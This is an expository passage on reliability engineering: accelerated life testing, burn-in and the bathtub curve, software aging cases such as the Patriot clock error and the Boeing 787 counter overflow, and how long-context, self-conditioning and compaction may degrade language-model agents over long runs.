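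Sources disagree somewhat about what HALT failures represent. The National Research Council describes the test as inducing failures that are unlikely under normal operating conditions. GlobalSpec's *The 10 key elements of successful highly accelerated life testing* (2024), a guide for engineers, describes HALT as bringing out in a few days failures that could take months or years to appear in normal use. Both are probably right about some failures. The test doesn't show which kind a given failure is, so engineers have to study each one's cause. Escobar and Meeker mention a company that made a costly effort to remove a failure mode that would never have occurred in actual use.

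HALT is still popular because it takes days and engineers can run it early in a design, when replacing a part is cheap. It can also reveal a failure mode that nobody had thought of, whereas an accelerated life test needs a known mechanism. The two tests are therefore useful in sequence. *Reliability Assessment By Use-Rate Acceleration* (Doganaksoy, Hahn and Meeker, 2007) describes how engineers used both to develop a washing-machine motor. They first put components and a few prototype motors through short HALT runs, with temperature cycling, vibration and excess voltage, and removed the weaknesses they found. They then assessed the motor's life in a separate test that ran it more often than a household would. They took apart the four motors that failed and some that survived, and traced the failures to a manufacturing defect.

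### What must hold before stress hours count as normal hours

A conversion that worked for an older product is some evidence for a new one, but only if somebody has compared it with what happened in the field. Meeker, Escobar and Hong (2009), in *Using Accelerated Life Tests Results to Predict Product Field Reliability*, describe a model that connects the two, which engineers can then use for a future product in the same environment. They still need the new product to fail in ways that the model covers. For a chip, a battery or an AI agent, a tester can convert hours under stress into hours of normal use only if all of these hold:

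1. The failures under stress come from the same mechanism as the failures in normal use. Similar symptoms aren't enough, since plating and film growth both leave a battery with less capacity.
2. The tester knows how the stress changes the speed of that mechanism, from theory or from long experience with it.
3. The test levels and the use conditions both lie within the range where that relation holds.
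4. Somebody has checked the predictions against units that really ran for a long time under normal conditions.

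## Burn-in and the bathtub curve

A manufacturer that can't predict when a product will wear out can still try to catch the units that would fail in their first few weeks. Whether that is worth doing depends on how the hazard rate changes with age, which most engineers first learn as the bathtub curve. The hazard rate starts high because some units have defects, such as a cracked solder joint, and it falls as those units fail. It then stays low and roughly flat for years, with occasional failures from accidents like a power surge. Finally, it rises as the remaining units wear out. The Weibull shape parameter k is below 1 in the first phase, about 1 in the second, and above 1 in the third.

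The bathtub curve comes from human mortality. Life tables from the late 17th century showed many deaths in infancy, fewer in youth and middle age, and many again in old age. Engineers applied the same curve to vacuum tubes and early semiconductors in the 1940s and 1950s. IEEE's *Reliability Engineering* dates the discipline to the same period, when military electronics kept failing after the Second World War.

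Some of the early evidence for the flat middle of the curve was poor. Wong later blamed records that mixed equipment of different ages and included accidents and botched repairs. Mixing ages can produce a flat failure rate by itself. If a caretaker replaces each bulb in a large building when it fails, the bulbs' ages become mixed and the number failing each week levels off, even though every bulb wears out.

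### How many products follow the curve

The best-known evidence against the bathtub curve as a general law comes from airlines. In *Reliability-Centered Maintenance*, Nowlan and Heap (1978) used data from 1968 to sort the aircraft items United Airlines maintained into six failure patterns. The US Navy did the same for its own equipment in 1982.

| How the hazard changes with age | United Airlines | US Navy |
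|---|---|---|
| Bathtub | 4% | 3% |
| Flat or slowly rising, then clear wear-out | 2% | 17% |
| Slow rise with no clear wear-out age | 5% | 3% |
| Low when new, then a quick rise to a flat level | 7% | 6% |
| Flat throughout | 14% | 42% |
| High when new, then a fall to a flat level | 68% | 29% |

Only 4% of United's items followed the full bathtub curve, and 89% showed no sign of wearing out at the ages the airline observed. *Failure probability curves* (Zabawski, 2018) notes that a Swedish study of aircraft failures in 1973 came within four percentage points of United's figure for every pattern.

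Some of the parts in United's 68% may wear out at ages nobody observed, so these figures don't prove that most aircraft parts never wear out. Zabawski notes that the failure curve of an item with early failures looks exactly like the left half of a bathtub curve until somebody runs the item to old age, which people who want to avoid failures rarely do.

The data undermined the common practice of replacing working parts on a fixed schedule. If a part is most likely to fail when new, replacing a working one makes a failure more likely for a while. A joint task force of airlines and the US aviation regulator had already concluded in 1961 that reliability and the timing of overhauls were not necessarily connected.

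The Navy's equipment had far fewer early failures than United's. SUBMEPP's *U.S. Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data*, from the office that plans submarine maintenance, attributes this to the Navy testing equipment thoroughly and running it in before it enters service. It attributes the Navy equipment's greater wear-out partly to salt water. If the first explanation is right, the Navy's figures reflect successful burn-in, but ships and airliners differ in too many other ways for the comparison to confirm it.

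Klutke, Kiessler and Wortman (2003), in *A critical look at the bathtub curve*, show that a practical hazard function is unlikely to be falling near age zero, and they urge great care in using the curve to justify burn-in. If the hazard fell from the very start, more units would fail in the first minute than in the second. But a defect usually needs some time to grow into a failure, so the hazard should rise before it falls, as it did in some semiconductor data from the early 1960s.

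A short burn-in can make the defective units that pass it more likely to fail soon after delivery. Suppose some units in a batch have a small crack, and their lifetimes follow a Weibull distribution with shape k = 3 and a scale of 40 hours. A ten-hour burn-in catches 1.6% of them. A cracked unit that passes then has a 10% chance of failing in the customer's first ten hours, compared with 1.6% if the factory had shipped it without burn-in. A 100-hour burn-in would catch practically all the cracked units.

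### When burn-in is worth it

Burn-in uses up some of a unit's life to find out whether the unit is a good one. The usual way to judge the trade is to compare the mean remaining life of a unit that has survived b hours of burn-in with the mean life of a new one. The mean remaining life is

m(b) = (1/S(b)) × ∫ S(t) dt, with the integral running from b to infinity.

Burn-in lengthens the life a customer can expect if m(b) is greater than m(0). The three products below each have a mean life of 1,000 hours when new and go through a 100-hour burn-in.

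| | k = 0.5 (falling hazard) | k = 1 (constant hazard) | k = 2 (rising hazard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units that fail in the factory | 36% | 10% | 0.8% |
| Mean remaining life of the survivors | 1,447 hours | 1,000 hours | 907 hours |
| Chance of surviving the customer's first 100 hours, without burn-in | 64% | 90% | 99% |
| The same chance after burn-in | 83% | 90% | 98% |

If the hazard rate falls with age, units that survive burn-in are much better than new ones. If it is constant, the survivors are exactly as good as new, so the factory has destroyed a tenth of its stock without improving the rest. If it rises, burn-in catches almost no bad units and shortens the survivors' expected remaining life by 93 hours.

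Even in the first column, burn-in doesn't add any life to the units. Each unit built had an expected life of 1,000 hours. After burn-in, 64% of the units remain, with 1,447 expected hours left each, or about 925 hours for every unit built. The manufacturer gains only if a failure in the factory costs less than a failure in a customer's home, which is usually true, sometimes by a wide margin.

For a product that also wears out, a falling hazard isn't quite enough. The mean remaining life changes at the rate

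m′(b) = h(b)m(b) − 1,

so another hour of burn-in lengthens it only while the hazard is above 1/m(b). Take the maker of power supplies from earlier, and suppose that 2% of the units have a bad joint and a constant hazard of 0.02 per hour, while the others all run for exactly 10,000 hours. The mean life of a new unit is 9,801 hours. Burn-in raises the mean remaining life to a peak of about 9,881 hours after roughly 70 hours, when the hazard has dropped to about one in 10,000 per hour. At 200 hours the hazard is still falling, but the survivors have a mean of only 9,796 hours left, slightly less than a new unit.

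A hospital might still prefer the longer burn-in. After 70 hours, about one in 200 of the remaining power supplies has a bad joint, and after 200 hours, about one in 2,700 does. Someone who mainly wants to avoid early failures would give up 85 hours of average life for that reduction. *Burn-In* (Block and Savits, 1997), a survey of the research, has the criteria for choosing the best length as one of its main subjects.

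Burn-in is worth doing only if the batch contains enough weak units. Hester and colleagues compared failure data on screened and unscreened parts in commercial aerospace, covering about 638,000 components, and found that further screening of high-quality parts added nothing to what their manufacturers had already done. Burn-in is still useful for the newest chips, where small variations in manufacturing cause some defects that designers cannot yet prevent.

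### Why the hazard can fall when no unit improves

A falling hazard often reflects heterogeneity, meaning unseen differences between units. It can also occur because individual units improve with age, as an engine does when its parts wear smooth against each other.

If half the units in a batch have a constant hazard of 0.1 per hour and the other half have a constant hazard of 1.0, the pooled hazard starts at the average, 0.55. The weak units fail quickly, so after one hour they make up 29% of the survivors and the pooled hazard is 0.36. After two hours they make up 14% and the pooled hazard is 0.23. By five hours only about 1% of the survivors are weak and the pooled hazard is 0.11, an 80% drop, although each surviving unit is as likely to fail in the next hour as it was when new.

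A short formula describes the general case. At any age,

slope of the pooled hazard = average slope of the units' own hazards − variance of the hazards among the survivors.

In the example, each unit's hazard has a slope of zero. The initial variance of the hazards is 0.45² ≈ 0.20, so the pooled hazard starts falling at 0.20 per hour per hour. The formula also shows that the pooled hazard can fall while every unit is wearing out, if the units' hazards differ enough.

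Failure times alone can't always reveal which explanation is right. *Mortgage Burnout and Selection Effects in Heterogeneous Cox Hazard Models* (2026) works through a convenient case, in which each member of a pool has a constant hazard and those hazards follow a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive quantities. The pooled hazard is then

h(t) = h(0)/(1 + ct),

where c is the variance of the initial hazards divided by their mean. A pool of identical members whose own hazards all fell along this curve would produce the same pattern of failure times. If each unit fails only once, a larger sample won't help to tell the two apart.

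The explanations can still give different predictions for long runs. In the two-group example, the pooled hazard cannot fall below 0.1, the hazard of the good units. A Weibull hazard curve with k below 1, fitted to the first few hours, would keep falling toward zero and make the survivors look safer than they are.

Frank Proschan's *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (1963) made engineers take this seriously. Proschan had records of repeated failures in the air-conditioning systems of 17 Boeing 720 airliners. When he pooled the times between failures from all the planes, the hazard appeared to fall, which is odd for machines with moving parts. The longer a system had run since its last repair, the less likely it seemed to fail soon.

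Each system had failed and been repaired many times, so Proschan could test each plane's failure times for a trend. He combined the results and found no significant trend. Each plane seemed to have a constant hazard, but some planes had higher hazards than others. He then tested the pooled intervals against the assumption that all the planes shared a single constant hazard and got a p-value of 0.007, so chance alone would rarely produce such a strong apparent decline. The long intervals in the pool came mostly from the planes with lower hazards. An airline that relied on the pooled curve might have concluded that its air conditioners became less likely to fail as time passed after a repair, instead of investigating the planes with the highest hazards.

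A later reanalysis of the same records, Lindqvist's *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (2006), mostly supports Proschan. Lindqvist fitted models with and without differences between planes. The intervals between failures were consistent with an exponential distribution, and the planes clearly differed, with failure rates typically about a third above or below the average. But Lindqvist also found a slight trend that Proschan had missed, with failures becoming about 12% more frequent for each doubling of a system's age (p = 0.022). So the systems were probably deteriorating slowly, even though the pooled intervals made them seem to improve with running time.

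Lindqvist explains that an analyst can generally identify hidden differences only when each unit fails several times, or when several units share the same hidden quality. The 17 planes met the first condition, but a batch of power supplies that each fail once does not. The factory can still take the failed units apart to inspect them.

### What the unit would be for copied software

When a batch's hazard rate falls because the batch mixes weak and strong units, burn-in works purely by removing the weak ones. The units must differ in how likely they are to fail, the differences must last after the test, and the factory must be able to discard the bad units. Power supplies meet these conditions easily, but exact copies of a program all have the same faults, so there are no weaker copies to remove.

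For a language model, the most obvious unit is probably the model version, a fixed set of the numbers that training produces. A company may run thousands of copies of one version. Running them all for a day and deleting the ones that fail would achieve nothing, because the remaining copies are identical to the deleted ones. What the company learns from a failure applies to every copy, so it should find the cause and fix it in all of them. Engineers call this reliability growth, and in hardware too it depends on redesign. Jones's *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing* describes a process of testing, finding the causes of failures and changing the design. A laboratory could also train several versions and release only the best, but it would then be choosing between a few designs rather than screening a batch of units.

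A configuration, meaning a model version together with its instructions, tools and settings, is a better candidate. Two configurations of the same model can behave very differently. A company with 200 customer-service agents, each set up by a different team, could run every one for a day on sample requests and withdraw those that fail. This is fairly close to burn-in, but the result holds only until somebody edits the instructions or the provider replaces the model, whereas a power supply keeps the same solder joints after it passes. The company can also copy a passing configuration at almost no cost, which a factory can't do with a good power supply, but every copy will have any fault the test missed.

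The smallest plausible unit is a session, one run of an agent from a fresh context until it stops. Sessions of the same configuration differ, partly because models usually generate text with some randomness and partly because the tasks differ. An operator can abandon a session that is going badly, but a session that has gone well for an hour has an hour of added text in its context. It may therefore not be the same unit that passed the test, and the next session will start without that text.

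A good record may also have little to do with the agent. If half of an agent's tasks have a hazard of 0.1 per hour and the other half 1.0, the pooled hazard across sessions will fall from 0.55 to 0.11 in five hours, just as it did for the mixed batch. A falling hazard fitted to those runs would describe the mix of tasks, and the operator can't remove the hard tasks from future work.

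## Soak testing software that does not wear out

A program's instructions are the same after a year of running as they were on the first day. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) notes that a program's faults are also there from the start. Running the program changes its state, such as the contents of its memory and the values of its counters. Some faults damage that state slightly each time they are triggered, and the program fails only once enough damage has accumulated. Researchers call this software aging, although nothing deteriorates physically and a restart usually clears the damage.

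The router that loses a little memory with every new connection has a memory leak, probably the most familiar kind of aging. Memory can also become fragmented. A program may have 100 megabytes free but be unable to store a 10-megabyte image because the free space is scattered in small gaps. Rounding errors can add up over millions of calculations, and a counter can run past the largest number it can hold. Trivedi (2021), in *Accelerated Life Testing (ALT) Applied to Software Systems*, adds locks that a program never releases and background tasks that never end. In all these cases, the failure comes some time after the fault first acts, so the software will pass a test shorter than that delay.

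### Two clocks that ran too long

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an incoming Scud, which hit an Army barracks and killed 28 Americans. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the GAO, which investigates for the US Congress, traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

The computer counted tenths of a second from the moment it started, then converted the count into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal, and the computer kept only 24 bits. Each tick therefore came out about 0.000000095 seconds short. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, so the error had reached 0.34 seconds. The computer used the time to work out the range gate, the area where the radar should look next for a missile. GAO calculated how far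 the error would shift the range gate.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of continuous operation, the target falls outside the range gate. A Patriot battery that had run for 100 hours could not track a Scud, but restarting it every ten hours would have prevented this failure.

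The Army had a warning two weeks earlier, when Israeli data showed that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. Project officials knew that the system would lose a Scud at a 50% shift. Because the shift grows in proportion to running time, it would reach 50% after 20 hours. Accelerated degradation tests use the same reasoning, though this case needed no added stress. But the Army didn't use the data to work out a safe running time. Its officials assumed that other users ran their batteries for less than eight hours at a time, because the system was designed to move often and operate for only a few hours in one place.

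Army officials corrected the software, and on 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The corrected version reached Dhahran the day after the attack. Until then, restarting the system every few hours would have been enough to avoid the fault, and each restart took only 60 to 90 seconds. The Army later ran an endurance test to check that long run times caused no other problems.

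In the second case, a laboratory test revealed the fault before it did any harm. The generator control units on a Boeing 787 each have a software counter that overflows after 248 days of continuous power, which puts the unit into a failsafe mode. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, explained in an order in the Federal Register (2015) that if an aircraft's four main control units had started together, they would all enter this mode at once and the aircraft would lose all its alternating-current power, even in flight. The order doesn't give the size of the counter, but a likely explanation is a signed 32-bit counter of hundredths of a second, which would overflow after 248.6 days.

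Having four control units protects much less against a counter reaching its limit than against a part wearing out. Four parts rarely wear out at the same moment, but identical software started at the same time reaches the limit at the same time.

### Starting in a late state

Part of a program's age is a number in memory, so a software tester can sometimes set it directly, whereas a lamp maker can't set a new lamp's age to 20,000 hours. To test the 787's counter, an engineer could load it with a value five minutes short of the limit, switch on the control unit and watch for ten minutes. For the Patriot, the engineer could set the count to 3.6 million ticks and feed the system a simulated Scud. Neither test needs an acceleration factor, because the software runs through those last few minutes at normal speed under normal conditions.

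But the engineer has to know which number to change. Before anyone suspected the clock, a tester had no particular reason to set it to 100 hours. A cautious tester can do somewhat better by starting every counter near its limit and every clock at a large value, which would catch a class of faults without anyone having to guess which counter causes them.

Fragmented memory is harder to recreate, because its state late in a run is an arrangement of thousands of blocks left by a long history of requests. A tester who invents such an arrangement may produce one that never occurs in real use, or miss the one that causes trouble. Butler and Finelli describe a full test for a system whose failure rate changes during a mission, mainly to show how much harder testing would become. The tester would have to put the system into a random state belonging to a given mission time, feed it random inputs,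 and repeat this for every time of interest.

The surest way to find out what state a system will be in after 1,000 hours is to run it for 1,000 hours. The tester can then save a complete copy of that state and start hundreds of short tests from it. This saves a lot of time when testing how the system handles different inputs at that age, but it can't show how much one 1,000-hour run differs from another, because all the tests start from the same run.

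### Restarting before the failure

Operators often deal with aging without finding the fault. In *Software rejuvenation*, Huang, Kintala and colleagues (1995) named the practice of stopping a program in an orderly way and immediately restarting it in a clean internal state. They proposed doing this periodically for servers that are supposed to run forever, when they are least busy. The FAA's first remedy for the 787 was similar. Airlines had to cut the aircraft's electrical power at least every 120 days, a job estimated to take one hour. Three years later, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) required new software in the control units, which ended the need for the power-downs.

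Restarting a program, like replacing a working aircraft part, lowers the risk of failure only if the failure rate rises with running time. Otherwise the restart only causes some downtime. In a mathematical model from *A workload-based analysis of software aging, and rejuvenation*, the failure rate increases as leaks accumulate but settles towards a constant if there are none.

A restart schedule also changes how long a test has to be. If an operator restarts a server every night, no copy runs for more than 24 hours, so running many separate 24-hour tests covers every age a copy reaches. This works only if the restart clears everything that builds up, and it would not clear a database that has been growing for three years.

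### Speeding up a leak

To choose a restart interval, an operator needs to know how long the program usually lasts, but observing enough failures to estimate this can take months. Trivedi describes an accelerated life test that avoided this wait for a version of the Apache web server with a known memory leak. Pages that the server builds on request caused the leak, and larger pages made it worse, so the researchers used page size as the stressor. They ran seven tests at each of three page sizes above normal and counted a server process as failed once it grew beyond 100 megabytes. They measured life in requests instead of hours.

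An inverse power law with an exponent of about 2 fitted the results, so doubling the page size cut the life to roughly a quarter. The model predicted a mean life of about 36,500 requests at the normal page size of 200 kilobytes. Tests at that size then gave a mean of about 34,400, so the prediction was 6% too long. The 21 accelerated tests took 105,600 requests in total, compared with about 721,000 for the same number of tests at normal size.

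This is good evidence that accelerated life testing can work for software, but the test depended on prior knowledge. The testers had already identified the leak and found a stressor that drove it. The software's lifetime under normal conditions was also short enough for them to check the prediction directly.

The fitted Weibull shape k was about 19, far higher than in the hardware examples. If that shape also holds at the normal page size, a process has only about a two-in-a-million chance of failing in the first half of its typical lifetime, measured in requests handled. A thousand servers could all run that far without a failure, and nearly all would still fail later, after about the same number of requests.

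An accelerated degradation test, which tracks the leak's growth, can save more time. *Accelerated degradation tests applied to software aging experiments* (Matias, Barbetta and colleagues, 2010) used this method on a web server and cut the experiment time by a factor of about 685, nearly a hundred times the saving from the Apache life test. The method requires a second extrapolation, from the measured decline to the moment of failure, in addition to the one from stress to normal use.

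Another approach is to add a memory leak deliberately. In *Injecting Memory Leaks to Accelerate Software Failures*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues changed the search page of a simulated online bookstore so that it lost about a megabyte of memory at random intervals. Without the added leaks, the program's memory use grew by about 0.012 kilobytes per second over four and a half days. The added leaks raised this to between 56 and 166 kilobytes per second. The program could use at most 128 megabytes, which would last about 40 minutes at the lowest of those rates and about four months at the normal rate. Even the weakest stress was therefore over 4,000 times the normal level, which is a very long way to extrapolate. An injected leak can show how the bookstore behaves when memory runs short, but not whether the natural leak would continue at a steady rate for four months.

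Zhao and colleagues point out that software engineering has no standard set of stressors, so testers have to find a suitable one by experiment for each program.

Code written by language models can age too. *Investigating Software Aging in LLM-Generated Software Systems* (Santos, Andrade and Natella, 2025) reports tests of four small web applications generated with an AI coding platform. Each ran under heavy load for 50 hours after passing functional tests.

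| Application | Memory use over 50 hours | Trend in response time |
|---|---|---|
| Image converter | Rose | Slower, with spikes near hours 18 and 41 |
| Credit-card password manager | Rose by about 1.5 gigabytes | Faster overall, with a spike near hour 25 |
| Process monitor | Rose, mostly after hour 30 | Slower, after improving at first |
| Service availability checker | Rose | Slightly faster, but erratic |

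The increase in memory use is clearer than the loss of performance, because response times improved in two of the four. Santos and colleagues measured the memory use of the whole machine, so some of the growth may not have been leaks. They also didn't test human-written versions, so the results don't show whether code from language models ages faster than other code.

The process monitor's results are a good reason to run long tests. Its response time fell during the first 20 hours, then rose from about hour 25 until the test ended. A tester who stopped after an ordinary working day would have concluded that it was getting faster. Even a 50-hour test would miss some failures. If the password manager's memory use kept growing at the same rate, it would fill the machine's 16 gigabytes in about 20 days.

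### What a run without failures can show

Most soak tests of good software end without a failure, and the tester then has to decide what that is worth. If the hazard is a constant λ per hour, the chance of running for T hours without a failure is exp(−λT). To show with confidence C that the hazard is below some limit λ₀, the tester needs a run so long that a system at the limit would probably have failed:

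T = −ln(1 − C) / λ₀.

For 90% confidence that the hazard is below one failure per 1,000 hours, T is 2.303 × 1,000, or 2,303 hours. A system with exactly that hazard would have a 10% chance of running that long without failing. The required time rises to 2,996 hours for 95% confidence and 4,605 hours for 99%.

A single test of 2,303 hours takes 96 days. If the system fails once during that time, the tester needs about 3,890 hours in total, with no second failure, to support the same claim. A system ten times better than the limit, averaging one failure every 10,000 hours, still has about a one in five chance of failing within the 2,303 hours. A three-week run of an AI agent without a failure, as in some multi-week experiments, would show only that the hazard is below about one failure per 220 hours.

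If the hazard is constant, testers can run 100 copies for 23 hours each and finish within a day. Otherwise, the copies provide information only about the first 23 hours. Suppose an engineer had tested 100 of the 787's control units for 60 days each. With no overflow in 144,000 total hours, the formula would have put the hazard below one failure per 62,000 hours with 90% confidence, but every unit would still have failed on day 248.

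A tester can make the same error by counting requests instead of hours. Suppose the Apache process has handled 30,000 requests at normal page size without reaching its limit. If each request were an independent trial with the same chance of failure, the tester could be 90% confident that this chance is below one in 13,000, and that the process has at least a 46% chance of getting through another 10,000 requests. With the fitted shape of 19, the real chance of getting through them is practically zero. Each request left a little less memory for the next, so the requests were not independent.

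*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. Software with an unacceptably high failure probability may still be very likely to pass a long test. Salako and Zhao include the assessor's doubts about independence in the calculation, and they illustrate the method with a safety system for a nuclear power plant. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) calculates the worst prediction consistent with what the assessor can justify believing before the test. This calculation still assumes independent trials, and Salako and Muhammad warn that small departures from independence can matter a great deal.

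### Failure rates too low to test

Some software has to be far more reliable than one failure per 1,000 hours. Butler and Finelli considered systems such as aircraft controls, with a required failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. At a constant failure rate, a tester with one copy would wait an average of ten billion hours, or about 1.1 million years, to see a failure. Ten thousand copies would reduce this to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli note that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies.

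The paper also examines several ways around the problem, including extrapolating from the improvement that comes with fixing bugs. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input dropped from 98% to less than 0.1% as testers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft standard after 23 bugs had been fixed, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

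Faster testing helps if the system rarely receives inputs in normal use. If it receives one input a day and the test takes a tenth of a second per input, the expected testing time falls to 1.3 years. Flight controls, however, process ten or more inputs every second. Systems that receive fewer inputs usually take longer to process each one, and the tester needs a way to check every answer.

The third idea is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, they should fail together only about once in ten billion hours. But independence is hard to justify. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. If two versions actually failed together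 once every ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not include one such failure.

Butler and Finelli concluded that testing cannot establish such low failure rates, whether or not the software has backups. Their argument is strong, and it assumes a constant hazard, which is the easy case for testing. The argument doesn't apply to moderate requirements, for which a few thousand hours of testing may be enough.

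Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion that year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they found that it still held, but objected to readers who had taken the 1993 paper to set a fixed numerical limit for all software. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but this moved much of the doubt to the test equipment and to the program that decides whether each answer is correct.

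They also argued that careful design and mathematical proof are mainly evidence that a program has no relevant faults at all, and they call the chance of this its probability of perfection. Such evidence can be informative when failure-free running time is not. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that a control unit has a counter that overflows on day 248. After 200 days without a failure, the chance is still 50%, because the unit would have run perfectly either way, whereas reading the code for ten minutes might settle the question.

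Ashmore (2014) is more hopeful about measuring software reliability, arguing in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that it is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Ashmore also argues that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Strigini (2025) also notes that scheduled air travel is remarkably safe. Airliners have flown far more hours than any test programme could provide, but most of those hours came after regulators had approved the aircraft.

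## What could age in a language-model agent

A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, usually stay the same during a run. If an agent becomes less reliable, something outside the weights must have changed, just as the Apache server's memory filled up while its code stayed the same. The candidates are a longer context, the agent's own mistakes, repeated compaction, a growing memory store, the files or accounts it has altered, and updates that people make to the system around it.

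Any of these could make an agent fail late in a run. But to predict a long run from a short test, a tester also needs a rate law, a formula for how fast the process goes under given conditions. For slow chemical reactions, chip makers use the Arrhenius relation.

### A longer context

Models tend to follow instructions less well as the context grows, but length may not be the main cause. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models tracked values that changed repeatedly. Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of interfering updates. It fell in the same way when the number of tracked items grew but the length of the text did not. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy dropped from almost 100% with two items to below 5% with 46, or about 21 percentage points each time the number of items doubled.

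Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, used a 400-step bookkeeping task to see which abilities decline. Each message contained a record with a code and two numbers. Qwen3-8B, a small model, had to number the record, add the two numbers, and say whether the code had appeared before. In 20 runs on one machine, it never misnumbered a record in 8,000 steps, and its addition stayed fairly steady. But the hazard of its first mistake about repeated codes rose about sixfold, from 0.0019 per step in the first 200 steps to 0.011 afterwards.

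Part of the increase in errors came from repeats 150 or 300 steps apart, which could only occur late in a run, so the second half of the task was partly a harder test. The rest came from false alarms, which rose from 1 in 3,860 new codes to 39 in 3,740. The model had not become worse at spotting repeats from 5 or 40 steps earlier. Serval notes that the design can't separate the effects of time, context length and the number of codes already seen.

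The numbering failed in all 20 runs when Serval put a block of irrelevant text before every record.

### The agent's own mistakes

A language model learns to continue text in a likely way, so a history full of mistakes might make further mistakes more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separated this effect from the effect of a long context. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. On every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Most models got the first turn right almost every time, but even Qwen3-32B, the best of the smaller models, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

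The researchers then rewrote the history the model saw before turn 100. In one version, every earlier answer was correct, so any loss of accuracy came from the long context. In the others, they inserted a chosen share of wrong answers. They counted turn 100 as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, so length alone barely reduced their accuracy. But their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning, and making models larger didn't remove it.

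The Qwen3 thinking models, which write out their reasoning before answering, kept a stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right instead of continuing the text in a likely way. The system also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model may approach each turn afresh.

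Many current agents use thinking models, so self-conditioning may matter less now than it did for models without written reasoning. Sinha and colleagues also read records of failed runs on three agent benchmarks and estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. This evidence is weaker because an agent can also repeat a mistake because it never understood the task.

An agent can also do every new step correctly and still carry an old error forward. Serval added 10 to the record number in the model's own history, and the model kept counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. Reminding it of the right number before each record corrected all 20 runs within two steps. An error like this doesn't grow, but it may stay until something outside the model corrects it. Recovery also seems to get harder in longer jobs. In *SkillHorizon* (2026), agents recovered from 84.4% of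 local failures within three further checks on the smallest workloads, but from only 69.6% on workloads about sixteen times as large.

### Long repetitive tasks

If mistakes were independent and equally likely at every step, the chance of a perfect answer would fall exponentially with the length of the task. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this on tasks that repeat one simple operation, such as replacing each letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet. It also used long additions and a kind of multiplication from quantum mechanics. The models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had no access to calculators or code.

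The exponential formula did not fit the results for any of the 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy stayed high for short tasks and then dropped sharply, reaching 50% at lengths from 7 to 344 steps, far below the models' context limits. Four other formulas described the drop about equally well, and the one with the best score on 14 of the 19 curves has the same form as the Weibull curve. All four put the drop at nearly the same length, but the data weren't enough to establish which formula is right or what causes the drop.

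Each point on these curves comes from a separate set of tasks, so they are not survival curves. The model also sees the whole task before it starts, so step 10 of a 300-step task may be harder than step 10 of a 20-step task. If so, the curves show the effect of task size rather than of how long the agent has been running.

When Gemini 2.5 Pro did the multiplication in two parts, the length at which it was right half the time rose from about 80 to 136, and to 155 with three parts. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash lost much of this gain because it made mistakes recombining the parts. *OS-Marathon* (2026) tested agents on 100 repetitive computer tasks, such as processing a stack of receipts. Splitting failed there because errors passed from one sub-agent to the next, and a fresh context can't remove errors that are carried into it.

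### Repeated compaction

Each compaction is another chance to lose information the agent will need later. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) varied how often compaction happened during long research and programming tasks. The GPT models averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run when compaction was set to start at 160,000 tokens, and two or fewer when it was set to start at 380,000. The scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 barely changed, but the older GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with frequent compaction on one of the three benchmarks.

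The agents could recover most of what they lost by rereading their files, but the task's rules existed only in the context. In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild a program without copying the original, using the internet, or producing an unoriginal version. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth.

The simplest rate law would be that each compaction removes a constant fraction of the remaining rules. If that fraction were a third, almost no rules would be left after ten compactions, but about one rule was. Perhaps some rules are easier to keep, so the survivors are the durable ones, as in a mixed batch after burn-in. A rule may also become more likely to survive once a summary has stated it clearly. The runs that reached a tenth compaction covered only two programs and may have differed from the others.

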